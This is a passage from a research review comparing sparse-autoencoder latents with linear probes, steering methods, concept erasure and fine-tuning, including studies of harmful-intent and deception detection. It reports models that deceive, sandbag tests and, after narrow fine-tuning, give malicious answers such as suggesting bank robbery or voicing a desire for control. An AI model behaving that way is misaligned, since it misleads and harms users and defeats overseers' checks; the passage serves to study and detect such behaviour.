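Most studies of such detectors report the AUC, which is the probability that a detector scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. In the example, one narrow latent has an AUC of 0.54 and all ten together have 0.90, so a latent can score near chance on a broad concept and still detect its own topic well.

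### Harmful intent in Gemma 2 9B

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared how well latents and linear probes detect harmful intent in prompts, using the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. Their 4,046 training prompts combined harmful requests from one public dataset with harmless ones from another. They made the task harder by adding jailbreaks (text meant to get a model to answer a request it would normally refuse) and by rewriting some harmful texts to make them harmless, for example by asking how many words the text contains. A second test set of 3,850 prompts used different datasets, jailbreaks and rewrites.

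The linear probe had an AUC of 1.0 on the training and validation prompts and 0.999 on the shifted set. The best single latent could not separate even the training prompts. Using five or more latents closed most of the gap, and about 20 were enough to fit the training data, but these small groups did distinctly worse than the probe on the shifted prompts.

We would expect to need several latents if the dictionary spreads a broad concept over narrower units, but this doesn't fully explain the loss on shifted prompts. Smith and colleagues also trained a linear probe on the dictionary's reconstruction of each activation. If the reconstruction is accurate, the way the dictionary divides the concept doesn't affect how well this probe works. Its AUC was only about 0.002 lower than the ordinary probe's on test prompts like those in training, but 0.04 to 0.05 lower on shifted prompts. Part of the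 gap on shifted prompts therefore comes from information missing from the reconstruction.

The dictionaries were originally trained on ordinary documents. Further training on chats closed about half of the gap between them and the probe, which suggests that they originally had poor latents for some properties common in chats.

Smith and colleagues leave open whether the model has a single concept of harmful intent or the label covers many concepts that only a probe can combine. They also note that they had used latents to find and remove accidental differences between the harmful and harmless prompts, which presumably made the linear probe generalise better too.

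### 113 tasks and a living room in French

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested a much wider range of targets. Their 113 yes-or-no tasks included whether a person plays basketball, whether a headline appeared on a front page, and whether a sentence is grammatical. They mainly used Gemma 2 9B, with sparse autoencoders of about 16,000, 131,000 and one million latents. For each task, they picked the 16 or 128 latents whose average activity differed most between the two classes and trained a logistic regression on them. They compared this with five standard classifiers trained directly on the model's activations, including logistic regression and a small neural network.

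A practitioner would choose a method by its score on validation data, so Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether adding latents to the available methods improved the chosen method's test score. With up to 1,024 training examples, latents scored best on the validation data for 14 of the 113 tasks, but the average test score fell slightly. Adding latents also did not help on average with as few as two training examples, very unequal classes, or wrong labels. On eight test sets whose data differed from the training data, the latents often generalised worse than logistic regression.

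One of these sets involved a very narrow target, the phrase "living room". A single latent detected it in English with an AUC of 0.99, which fell to 0.64 after the experimenters translated the sentences into French. Across 15 languages, the latent was most active on the English phrase and inactive on the French one. Its automatic description mentions living rooms and parlours but not English, so anyone relying on the description would have expected a broader detector.

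Dictionary size made almost no difference, and if anything smaller dictionaries did slightly better. This is evidence against splitting as the main cause, because a limit of 16 latents should then hurt a dictionary of a million latents much more than one of 16,000. However, even the smallest of these dictionaries may already have split many broad concepts. Dictionaries with a higher L0 did better, and so did classifiers that used more latents.

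Kantamneni and colleagues also examined an earlier result in favour of latents, which came from combining each latent's activity over all the tokens of a text. In 60 of their tasks, the combined latents won 19.6% of the time against classifiers that used only the last token's activation. That share fell to 8.7% when the classifiers could also use all the tokens.

Scores for single latents also need a baseline. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared trained dictionaries with ones whose main parts stayed at random values. The best single latents in the partly random dictionaries classified text almost as accurately as the best in the trained ones, with gaps of 0.001 to 0.07. Among tens of thousands of latents, a few will match almost any label by chance, so one well-matched latent is weak evidence that the dictionary has learned the concept.

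### How much of the gap is granularity?

Artificial data can help separate the possible causes, because the experimenter knows every feature. On one such benchmark, *SynthSAEBench* (2026), linear probes detected the features with an average F1 score of 0.974, while the best sparse autoencoder reached about 0.88. Each label corresponds to exactly one feature, so the gap can't come from labels that are broader than the features, but the autoencoders could still have split or mixed some features.

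Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, looked for the faulty part of the dictionary. They generated activations from known features and kept certain combinations of features out of the training data. Errors on these held-out combinations could arise because the encoder chose the wrong latents or because the decoder vectors pointed in the wrong directions.

One test replaced the encoder with a slower procedure called sparse coding, which searches for the best few latents separately for each activation. With the true feature directions, this procedure identified a property in new combinations with about 97% accuracy. With the directions the sparse autoencoder had learned, it did hardly better than the autoencoder's own encoder, so the directions were the main problem. More training data did not fix them. It did help an older dictionary-learning method with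 100 features, but with thousands of features that method also failed to find the right directions.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues then compared the methods on eight text classification tasks in Gemma 2 2B. Sparse coding with a learned dictionary had an average accuracy of 95.8%, a linear probe 95.6% and a sparse autoencoder 94.6%. A dictionary can therefore match a linear probe when the test texts resemble the training texts, as they did here. This result revises the more pessimistic conclusion of 2025, but it doesn't show which method would work best on new combinations.

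These results suggest that granularity explains why a single latent fails on a broad target, but explains much less of the failure that remains when a classifier can use 20 or 100 latents. Poorly learned directions and missing information seem to matter more then. More data of the same kind may not help much, though text closer to the task did help in the harmful-intent experiment. Better average reconstruction may not be enough either. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about the experiments on 113 tasks, warns that average reconstruction may be a poor guide to performance on practical tasks.

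### Finding what nobody labelled

The best argument for narrow latents is that they can reveal distinctions nobody thought to label, as the base64 latents did. *BEHAVIORBOX* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) used narrow latents to find contexts where one language model predicts text better than another.

The usual measure of prediction is perplexity, which is e raised to the average negative log-probability per word, so lower is better. An average can hide large differences in rare contexts. Suppose two models differ only on one construction, which accounts for one word in 10,000, and one model gives those words a probability of 0.5 while the other gives them 0.2. Their average log-probabilities then differ by ln(2.5)/10,000, or about 0.00009, so if one model has a perplexity of 9.8, the other's differs by less than 0.001.

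BehaviorBox represents each word in a text by a vector of 770 numbers. Longformer, a separate model for long documents, supplies 768 of them, which describe the word in its context. The other two are the probabilities that the two models being compared gave to the word. Tjuatja and Neubig scaled up these probabilities to 70% of the vector's magnitude, because the sparse autoencoder they trained on the vectors might otherwise have ignored them. The autoencoder had 3,000 latents, about 50 of them active per word, and its training data was roughly 80 million words from web pages, code, papers, books and Wikipedia.

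For each latent, the researchers collected up to 50 of the words that activated it most. They kept the latent if the median difference between the models' probabilities exceeded 0.1, or if one model's probability was typically more than 2.7 times the other's. Claude 3.5 Sonnet described what the words had in common, and the researchers corrected or discarded poor descriptions. One group contained "were" in phrases like "if you were", and another contained exclamation marks after emotional statements.

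Tjuatja and Neubig compared versions of Llama 2 and OLMo 2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters. The larger models were better at archaic spellings and dialect. The chat version of Llama 7B had a worse perplexity than the original (13.9 against 9.9), but it did better on 17 of the 26 groups that distinguished the two. Llama and OLMo models of the same size differed by less than 0.1 in perplexity, yet these comparisons produced the most distinguishing groups. For example, Llama was better at predicting quotation marks and tabs, and OLMo at certain commas and semicolons.

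These differences are partly built into the method. The dictionary's input includes the two probabilities, so a latent can group words because the models disagree about them. In a more independent test, Tjuatja and Neubig had the two 13-billion-parameter models write 500 new texts each and counted eight strings, such as tabs and commas, that one model should use more often than the other. The frequencies of six of the eight differed significantly in the predicted direction.

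The dictionary describes texts using Longformer's vectors and how well the models predict those texts. It never received activations from Llama or OLMo, so the fine detail in these groups does not show how fine-grained the concepts in either model are. Using dictionaries with 4,000 or 5,000 latents did not consistently change the number or type of groups.

Narrow latents can also reveal faults in datasets. Smith and colleagues found that one of the latents that best separated their harmful and harmless prompts responded to question marks. Only the harmless prompts included questions, so a probe could have learned to detect punctuation instead of harm. Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar flaw in a dataset of human and machine writing, where the machine-written texts ended with a full stop more often. In a standard dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, one latent was active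 on many clearly ungrammatical sentences that were labelled as correct. A majority vote of three language models disagreed with 25% of 1,000 labels in this dataset.

Kantamneni and colleagues later used logistic regression to find the same problems, by looking at which examples or tokens received the highest scores. The latents were therefore not necessary, but they are practical because they separate the differences between two datasets, often with descriptions that others have already written. A probe combines all of those differences into one score.

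The same property may help before a model is fine-tuned on new data. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) tries to predict how well training in one domain will carry over to others, using the expected changes in a model's representations. The most affected 1% of latents accounted for a larger share of these changes than the most affected 1% of activation entries did, so there were fewer units to inspect.

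### One broad probe or several narrow ones

Anyone who trains a probe faces the same choice when labelling the examples. A researcher could label all deception alike, or train separate probes for evasion, concealment and outright lies. A small calculation shows when each should work. Suppose every kind of deception adds a shared direction b to the activation, plus a direction r of its own. All these directions are perpendicular and have length 1, and random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 affects every direction equally. The probe's direction is the average deceptive activation minus the average honest one. For n kinds in equal numbers, this is

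w = b + (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ)/n

The table gives the resulting AUC, and also shows what happens if the kinds have no shared direction.

| Training data | Shared direction: trained kind | Shared direction: new kind | No shared direction: trained kind | No shared direction: new kind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One kind | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| Ten kinds | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.67 | 0.50 |

If a model represents different kinds of a concept along a shared direction, a probe trained on ten kinds is slightly less accurate on each of them than a probe trained on that kind alone, but more accurate on new kinds. If there is no shared direction, the broad probe is weak on the kinds it was trained on and useless on any other. Transfer to a new kind is therefore better evidence that the model has a broad concept than success on the training kinds, provided the kinds don't share some irrelevant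 property.

Deception probes transfer unevenly across datasets. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) trained a probe on one deception dataset and tested it on three others. The AUC was 0.87 and 0.71 for two insider-trading scenarios, and 0.61 for sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming on a test. Probes trained on each of those three datasets, using only 100 dimensions of the activation space, reached 0.94, 0.95 and 0.87. The activations therefore contained the relevant information in all three cases, but the original probe's direction missed much of it.

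In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) varied the breadth of the label directly. They gave Gemma 2 9B an instruction to be honest or deceptive, followed by part of a factual statement, and trained a probe to predict from the model's activations which instruction it had received. One pair of instructions referred to deception in general, and sixteen other pairs described specific types, such as white lies, concealment and forgery.

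The general probe had an average AUC of 0.69 over ten test datasets. Choosing the best type-specific probe for each dataset raised this to 0.80. The largest gain was on a set of questions that pressure the model to lie by giving it a role, such as company spokesperson. The general probe scored 0.37 on this set, worse than guessing, while a probe for dishonesty under pressure scored 0.70. On a set where the model was simply told to lie, the general probe already scored 0.98.

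The average of 0.80 is optimistic because each probe was chosen using the test results. When Natarajan and colleagues chose a probe on half of a dataset and tested it on the other half, it was again the best of the sixteen 45% of the time, compared with 6% by chance. So luck explains only part of the gain. Choosing among differently worded general instructions in the same way would test whether some of the benefit comes from having more prompts to choose from.

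Natarajan and colleagues also generated a test set for each type of deception. The probe trained on the matching type beat the general probe on 12 of the 16 sets, but was among the best three on only eight. Many probes detected evasion, hoaxes and forgery well, whatever type they were trained on. The scores of six probes, including those for white lies, exaggeration and forgery, were strongly correlated (0.84 to 0.97). These results suggest that the model's activations represent a few broad kinds of deception, rather than one concept or sixteen.

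None of these experiments gradually adds types to the training data while testing on a held-out type. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) comes closest, because it varied the style of the training texts. Probes trained on plain examples failed after trivial changes in wording, while those trained on four additional styles also worked on unseen styles. The results for separate subject areas still supported using several probes rather than a single direction.

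However, using several probes raises the number of false alarms. If each of ten probes wrongly flags 1% of honest answers, and their mistakes are independent, together they flag 9.6%. To keep the total at 1%, a developer would have to raise each probe's threshold until it flags only about 0.1% of honest answers, and each probe would miss more of the deception it was trained to find.

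## Changing behaviour through broad or narrow concepts

Developers can change a model's behaviour by steering it, by removing a concept, or by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on new examples. With any of these methods, an intervention that is too broad may change behaviour that nobody meant to change, and one that is too narrow may leave some of the targeted behaviour unchanged.

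### Why a single word is hard to steer

A steering vector usually adds the same push at every token, which suits a concept that a text can express in many places but not one that should appear only once. Suppose that at each position in an answer, a model assigns a probability of 1% to enthusiastic words as a group and one in a million to the word "hooray". A vector that raises the log-odds of both by 5 increases the group's probability to 60%, but "hooray" appears in only 1.5% of 100-word answers.

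Raising the log-odds of "hooray" by 9.2 would produce the word about once per answer. A rise of 7.2 would produce it in only about 13% of answers, and a rise of 11.2 would produce it about seven times in each. A real vector's effect varies with the context, so the usable range may be wider. But a narrow vector can still fail, either by not producing its target or by repeating it.

*How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested related targets at three levels of detail. The target might be enthusiasm at the first level, celebratory emphasis at the second and the word "hooray" at the third. The test covered 72 concepts, eight at each level in each of three domains: language style, personality and sentiment. A language model gave each answer three scores from 0 to 4, for expressing the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the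 harmonic mean of the three, which is low if any one of them is low.

The table shows averages of the published scores for chat versions of Gemma 2 9B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. "Difference of means" takes the average activation on texts with the concept and subtracts the average on texts without it. RePS trains a vector on pairs of matching and non-matching answers.

| Method | What to express | How to express it | A fixed word or string |
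| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No steering | 0.99 | 1.02 | 0.07 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 2.85 | 3.06 | 2.98 |
| Difference of means | 2.79 | 2.80 | 0.13 |
| RePS | 2.89 | 2.75 | 1.31 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that control often degrades as targets become finer. In these averages, nearly all of the decline comes at the last step, where the target changes from a manner of writing to a fixed string. At that step, the concept score often stayed low even when stronger steering damaged the rest of the answer. RePS did ten times as well as the difference of means, so part of the failure comes from how researchers estimate the vector. The models can also produce the word when prompted to.

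*When is Your LLM Steerable?* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern with 150 concepts on three smaller models. An attempt counted as a success if the answer was coherent and contained the concept. Steering with the difference of means succeeded in 9% to 12% of attempts for low-level concepts, 21% to 30% for mid-level concepts and 20% to 27% for high-level concepts. These rates cover all the strengths tested, including many that were too weak or too strong, so they partly reflect how wide the range of usable strengths is. In one example, steering too strongly made a model answer a question about machine learning with a string of emojis.

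Neither study isolates the effect of breadth, because concepts at different levels also differ in kind. Fan and colleagues' low-level concepts mostly concern format, such as capital letters or bold type. Their high-level concepts include mentioning machine learning, which is a fairly narrow topic. A cleaner experiment would use the same method to steer a model towards animals, birds and robins, and count how often it writes about each.

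### Latents that detect and latents that steer

Templeton and colleagues steered Claude 3 Sonnet with single latents in ways that matched the latents' descriptions. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared latents with other steering methods on a larger scale. They took 500 concepts from the descriptions of latents in Gemma Scope and tested two layers each of the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. For each concept, they tried 14 steering strengths on five of ten instructions, then scored the best strength on the other five. Their steering score is again the harmonic mean of scores for concept, instruction and fluency, but it runs from 0 to 2.

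| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompting | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| LoRA (fine-tuning a few added weights) | – | 0.62 |
| ReFT-r1 (one vector trained for both tasks) | 0.94 | 0.54 |
| Difference of means | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| Latent chosen by its description | 0.70 | 0.17 |
| Latent chosen by its detection score | 0.92 | 0.16 |
| Linear probe | 0.94 | 0.10 |

A direction that detects a concept well can still be poor at steering it. The linear probe detected concepts about as well as any method but was among the worst at steering, and choosing latents by their detection scores did not improve steering. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) explains this by distinguishing latents that respond to the input from latents that affect the output. A latent that is active on the word "robin" may not make the model more likely to write about robins. A researcher who selects it for its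 accurate description could therefore fail to steer the model as intended, even if the latent is as broad or narrow as the researcher wanted.

Choosing latents more carefully seems to help a good deal. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) chose and labelled latents with a supervised procedure and came close to the LoRA score on the same benchmark. They call this a partial rebuttal, and it shows that latents scored low partly because of how Wu and colleagues matched them to concepts.

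The benchmark does not sort its concepts by breadth, and Wu and colleagues warn that automatic descriptions tend to be biased towards concepts tied to single tokens. Fan and colleagues chose not to use its concepts because many are very specific, such as terms for multi-layer structures. An answer about cooking can hardly include such terms and still follow the instruction. The scores may therefore be low partly because the concepts are narrow, but they don't measure how much better broad ones would do.

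### When one vector has to serve many contexts

Broad concepts pose a different problem because a model may express them differently in different contexts. Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, measured this variation with five pairs of contrasting prompts and 100 questions per concept. For each combination of prompt pair and question, they took the difference between activations with and without the concept. They call the variation across questions "concept granularity", although it measures how much a concept's direction changes, not how many cases the concept covers.

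The effect of this variation is easy to calculate for n differences of length 1, if every pair has the same cosine c. The cosine between their average and any one of them is

√[(1 + (n − 1)c) / n]

If 100 difference vectors of equal length have a pairwise cosine similarity of c = 0.8, their average has a cosine similarity of 0.90 with each of them, so it suits every context fairly well. With c = 0.1, that similarity is only 0.33, and 89% of the average's squared length is perpendicular to the direction that any given context needs. Steering hard enough to have an effect would then also change the activation a lot in irrelevant directions.

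Robertson and colleagues found that concepts with more variation needed more trials to tune (r = 0.44) and reached lower best scores (r = −0.46). They also cite Bas and Novak, who found that abstract behaviours were often easier to steer than highly specific ones. These results are compatible because a broad concept can have a stable direction. A formal tone, for instance, may change the activations in much the same way whatever the subject.

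The side effects of steering matter as well as its success. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) measures how consistent a latent's effect is across contexts and how much it changes other latents. Statistics that take little compute predicted both before any steering, but which statistics were useful depended on the model and the dictionary. The claim that narrow latents always steer more cleanly would therefore need testing on each model.

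### What should remain after a removal

Removing a concept has a clearer standard of success. If a developer removes "robin", the model should no longer recognise or describe robins, but it should still know about wrens (a sibling) and birds in general (the parent). If the developer removes "bird", the model should also lose robins and wrens but still know about fish and about animals in general.

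A linear example shows why this is difficult. Let b be a bird direction, and let r and w be the directions that distinguish robins and wrens, respectively, from other birds. All three are perpendicular to each other and have length 1, so the activation for a robin is b + r and for a wren is b + w. The table shows what is left of each activation after projecting out one direction.

| Direction removed | Robin becomes | Wren becomes |
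| --- | --- | --- |
| b + r (the whole robin vector) | 0 | ½b + w − ½r |
| r (only what is specific to robins) | b | b + w |
| b (what birds share) | r | w |

Removing the whole robin vector also removes half of the wren's bird component. Removing only r, the robin-specific part, leaves wrens intact and leaves the robin represented as an unspecified bird. Removing b, the shared bird part, affects both species, but the model can still tell them apart. A prompt that names a species may then bring back much of what the developer wanted to remove.

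Setting a latent to zero, by contrast, changes only the tokens on which the latent is active. A robin latent is inactive on wrens, so zeroing it leaves them unchanged. But if feature absorption has given that latent the direction b + r, zeroing it also removes the information that a robin is a bird.

### Cats, panthers and British Shorthairs

The most detailed measurements come from text-to-image models, not language models. *Erasing More Than Intended?* (2025) measures the effects of removing "cat" from such a model with an erasure method called ESD. It uses CLIP to identify what the generated images show. The last column below is the accuracy after erasure divided by the accuracy before it.

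| Prompt | Before | After | Share kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cat | 1.00 | 0.14 | 14% |
| Kitten | 1.00 | 0.29 | 29% |
| Tabby | 0.99 | 0.38 | 38% |
| British Shorthair | 0.90 | 0.47 | 52% |
| Panther | 0.84 | 0.42 | 50% |
| Lynx | 0.94 | 0.75 | 80% |
| Tiger | 1.00 | 0.94 | 94% |
| House | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% |

Erasing "cat" should have removed the British Shorthair, a breed of cat, and left the panther intact, but accuracy on both fell by about half. A stronger erasure would probably remove more of both. Testing an unrelated item such as a house does not show this damage. The published comparison also lacks a parent concept such as "animal", so it tests only part of the standard.

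*Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2025) found the same pattern more widely, with accuracy falling more for concepts closer to the erased one. After "a blue couch" was erased, for example, a model failed to draw a blue chair. But erasing a broad category such as vehicles or food removed too little, since prompts that named a narrower kind easily got around the erasure.

It may be hard to erase a concept fully without damaging related ones. *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (2026) tested the erasure of "horse". Local erasure worked when the prompt named a horse, but the horse came back when the prompt mentioned only the surroundings in which horses usually appear. Methods that prevented this also produced visibly worse donkeys and zebras. The paper attributes this to related animals sharing much of their context, which resembles Nava and Wyart's account of similar word vectors.

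### Removal and editing in language models

Language models may behave similarly, but there is less evidence for this. *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models* (2024) uses the model itself to classify whether a text contains the unwanted concept, then trains a small set of added weights to make such text less likely. It warns that changing one concept can affect related ones, so it adds a second set of texts on which the model must keep its original predictions. The choice of these texts matters. If the target were bioweapons, texts about vaccines might help protect knowledge of virology, but texts about cooking would do little.

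Editing a subject's category should change some of the model's other answers about it and leave others the same. *TAXI* (2024) tests edits such as turning a pitbull into a cat. The edit specifies only the new category, and the benchmark checks whether the animal's properties change to match. If the model classifies the pitbull as a cat but still predicts that it barks, the edit has changed the label but not the properties that should follow from it.

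Among the tests on language models described so far, targeted probe perturbation comes closest to the full standard, because it also checks the classes that should remain after a removal. But it measures only what a probe can detect, and its classes do not form a hierarchy. An experiment with robins, wrens, birds and fish would be simple to run on a language model and would fill much of this gap.

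### Narrow training and broad misbehaviour

Researchers choose the concept they steer or remove, but in fine-tuning they choose examples, and training determines how widely the model generalizes from them. The best-known case of broad generalization is emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues discovered in 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code, and it began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming.

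In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI repeated this with bad advice in eight domains, including health, law and car maintenance. Each dataset had 6,000 requests. They tested the models on 44 prompts and counted answers that showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on wrong advice about cars suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Training on correct advice had no such effect.

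To find out what had changed inside the model, they trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million latents on GPT-4o's middle layer. They kept the 1,000 latents whose average activity had increased most after fine-tuning, steered with each one, and selected the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment. The strongest was active on speech by morally questionable characters, so they called it a "toxic persona" latent. Several others responded to kinds of sarcasm, such as satirical bad advice. Adding the toxic persona latent's direction made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

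A single latent thus affected many kinds of answer, as one would expect of a broad concept, but not all of them. Steering with the toxic persona latent increased recommendations of illegal acts but not factual errors, while steering with a latent for sarcasm and satire did increase factual errors. Among the fine-tuned models, those trained on insecure code more often mentioned a desire for control, and those trained on bad advice more often gave harmful advice. No single latent reproduced the behaviour of any of these models. These results suggest that the models represent several fairly broad characters, each narrower than "evil" but broader than "writes insecure code".

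Wang and colleagues looked for latents that steer broad misalignment, so their selection favours latents with wide effects. They partly address this by ranking latents on the fine-tuning data, without the test prompts. The toxic persona latent and three sarcasm latents were still among the top 100.

Reversing the training gives some evidence that the broad trait of misalignment is separate from the narrow habit of writing insecure code. The misaligned code model lost nearly all its misalignment after only 35 training steps of four examples each, which makes 140 examples, although the paper gives 120. Retraining on secure code reduced the misalignment rate to 0.1%, and retraining on correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%. But the model retrained on health advice remained more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code.

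### Why a general solution could be easier to learn

The training examples don't specify how far the change in behaviour should extend. A model that learned a narrow solution would give bad medical advice and answer everything else as before. The dataset contains only medical questions, so researchers who want a narrow solution have to add a requirement that the model's other behaviour stay the same. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that Soligo and colleagues found the general solution much easier to reach than the narrow one, as measured by efficiency and stability.

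A linear example shows how this could happen. Suppose the model represents a medical question as g + d, where g is what all requests for advice share and d is specific to medicine. The vectors g and d are perpendicular, with squared lengths of 3 and 1. Fine-tuning learns a vector v, and the amount of bad advice on a question x is v · x. To fit the training data, v · x must equal 1 for medical questions.

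| Solution | Vector v | Length of v | Medical question | Financial question |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General | (g + d)/4 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Narrow | d | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Both solutions fit the training data perfectly, but the general one needs a change half as large. Training from zero reaches the general solution because each step adds a multiple of g + d. The narrow solution would also be unstable if training penalised large weights, because once the extra requirement was removed, v would drift towards the shorter vector.

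If real models work in a similar way, fine-tuning tends to change whatever the training examples share most strongly with other inputs. This would show which changes are easy to make from the concepts a model already has. It would not show that the model lacks narrower concepts, since imposing the extra requirement in the sketch still yields d.

Zhang and colleagues looked for a narrower solution without such a requirement. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice and varied how the learning rate rose and fell during training. They then looked for pairs of runs in which one had both lower training loss and better behaviour on general questions than the other. The largest difference was small and shrank as they added test questions, so it was probably noise. This modestly supports the idea that the general solution is easier to learn, because nothing in these schedules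 discouraged broad changes.

Their other data suggest that part of the effect may come from the loss of safety training. They fine-tuned models on human answers to chemistry questions from an online forum, using either the highest-voted or the lowest-voted answer to each question. The lowest-voted answers caused more misalignment, but even the highest-voted ones caused some.

### One persona, several, or none

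Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute that models acquire a general evil persona. They measured how far each of 822 prompts lay from the average training prompt in the original model's activations. After fine-tuning, the models gave more harmful answers to prompts closer to the training data. The rank correlation between distance and harm averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. In the linear sketch, too, a question that shares less of g with the training data gets a smaller response.

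Distance predicts a single answer less well than the correlation suggests, because Li and colleagues averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the best layer, although many other layers showed the same trend. For individual questions, Zhang and colleagues could predict 20% to 50% of the variance in alignment scores from activations before fine-tuning.

The format of the data also mattered. When Li and colleagues rewrote advice as code, or code as advice, while keeping the content, misalignment fell by 52.5% on average. In Olmo 3.1 32B, an open model, the misalignment directions from medical and financial training were similar (a cosine of 0.77), but those from medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04). The model trained on medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.5% of the time. Removing its own direction reduced this to 1.3%, but removing the insecure-code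 model's direction increased it to 15.3%. If misalignment were a single direction, removing either one should have reduced the misaligned answers.

Li and colleagues' comparison with a deliberately evil persona is less convincing. When they instructed four models to be evil, the correlation between distance and harm averaged −0.08, against −0.75 for fine-tuning. But the four values ranged from −0.66 to 0.69, and for Olmo the correlation was about the same with the instruction as with fine-tuning (−0.65).

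Other work from 2026 supports the persona account. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* that misalignment training strengthened latents for jailbreak personas, sarcasm and deception in four open-weight models. Steering with single latents made aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time and returned misaligned models to near their original rates of misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) extracts a group of persona directions before any fine-tuning and proposes that these existing directions make the broad solution easy to reach.

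The two accounts partly concern different kinds of breadth. Li and colleagues measure which prompts the change affects, while the persona studies measure which behaviours change together. Both sets of results would follow if a model amplified a toxic character mainly on prompts that resemble its training data. The claim that every dataset activates one universal concept of evil fits the evidence worst.

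The table compares the three interventions.

| Intervention | Effect of a broad unit | Effect of a narrow unit | Strength of evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Steering | Can change several behaviours at once; works best if its direction is stable across contexts | Often misses a fixed word or format; greater strength can damage the answer | Moderate: two benchmarks agree, but their levels differ in kind as well as breadth |
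| Removing a concept | Harms related concepts; prompts for narrower kinds can still succeed | Spares more neighbours, but the target can return through indirect prompts | Moderate for image models, weak for language models |
| Fine-tuning | Bad examples in one domain cause misbehaviour in others, mostly on prompts similar to the training data | Probably needs an extra requirement to leave other behaviour unchanged | Strong that broad effects occur; moderate that the general solution is easier; the role of personas is disputed |
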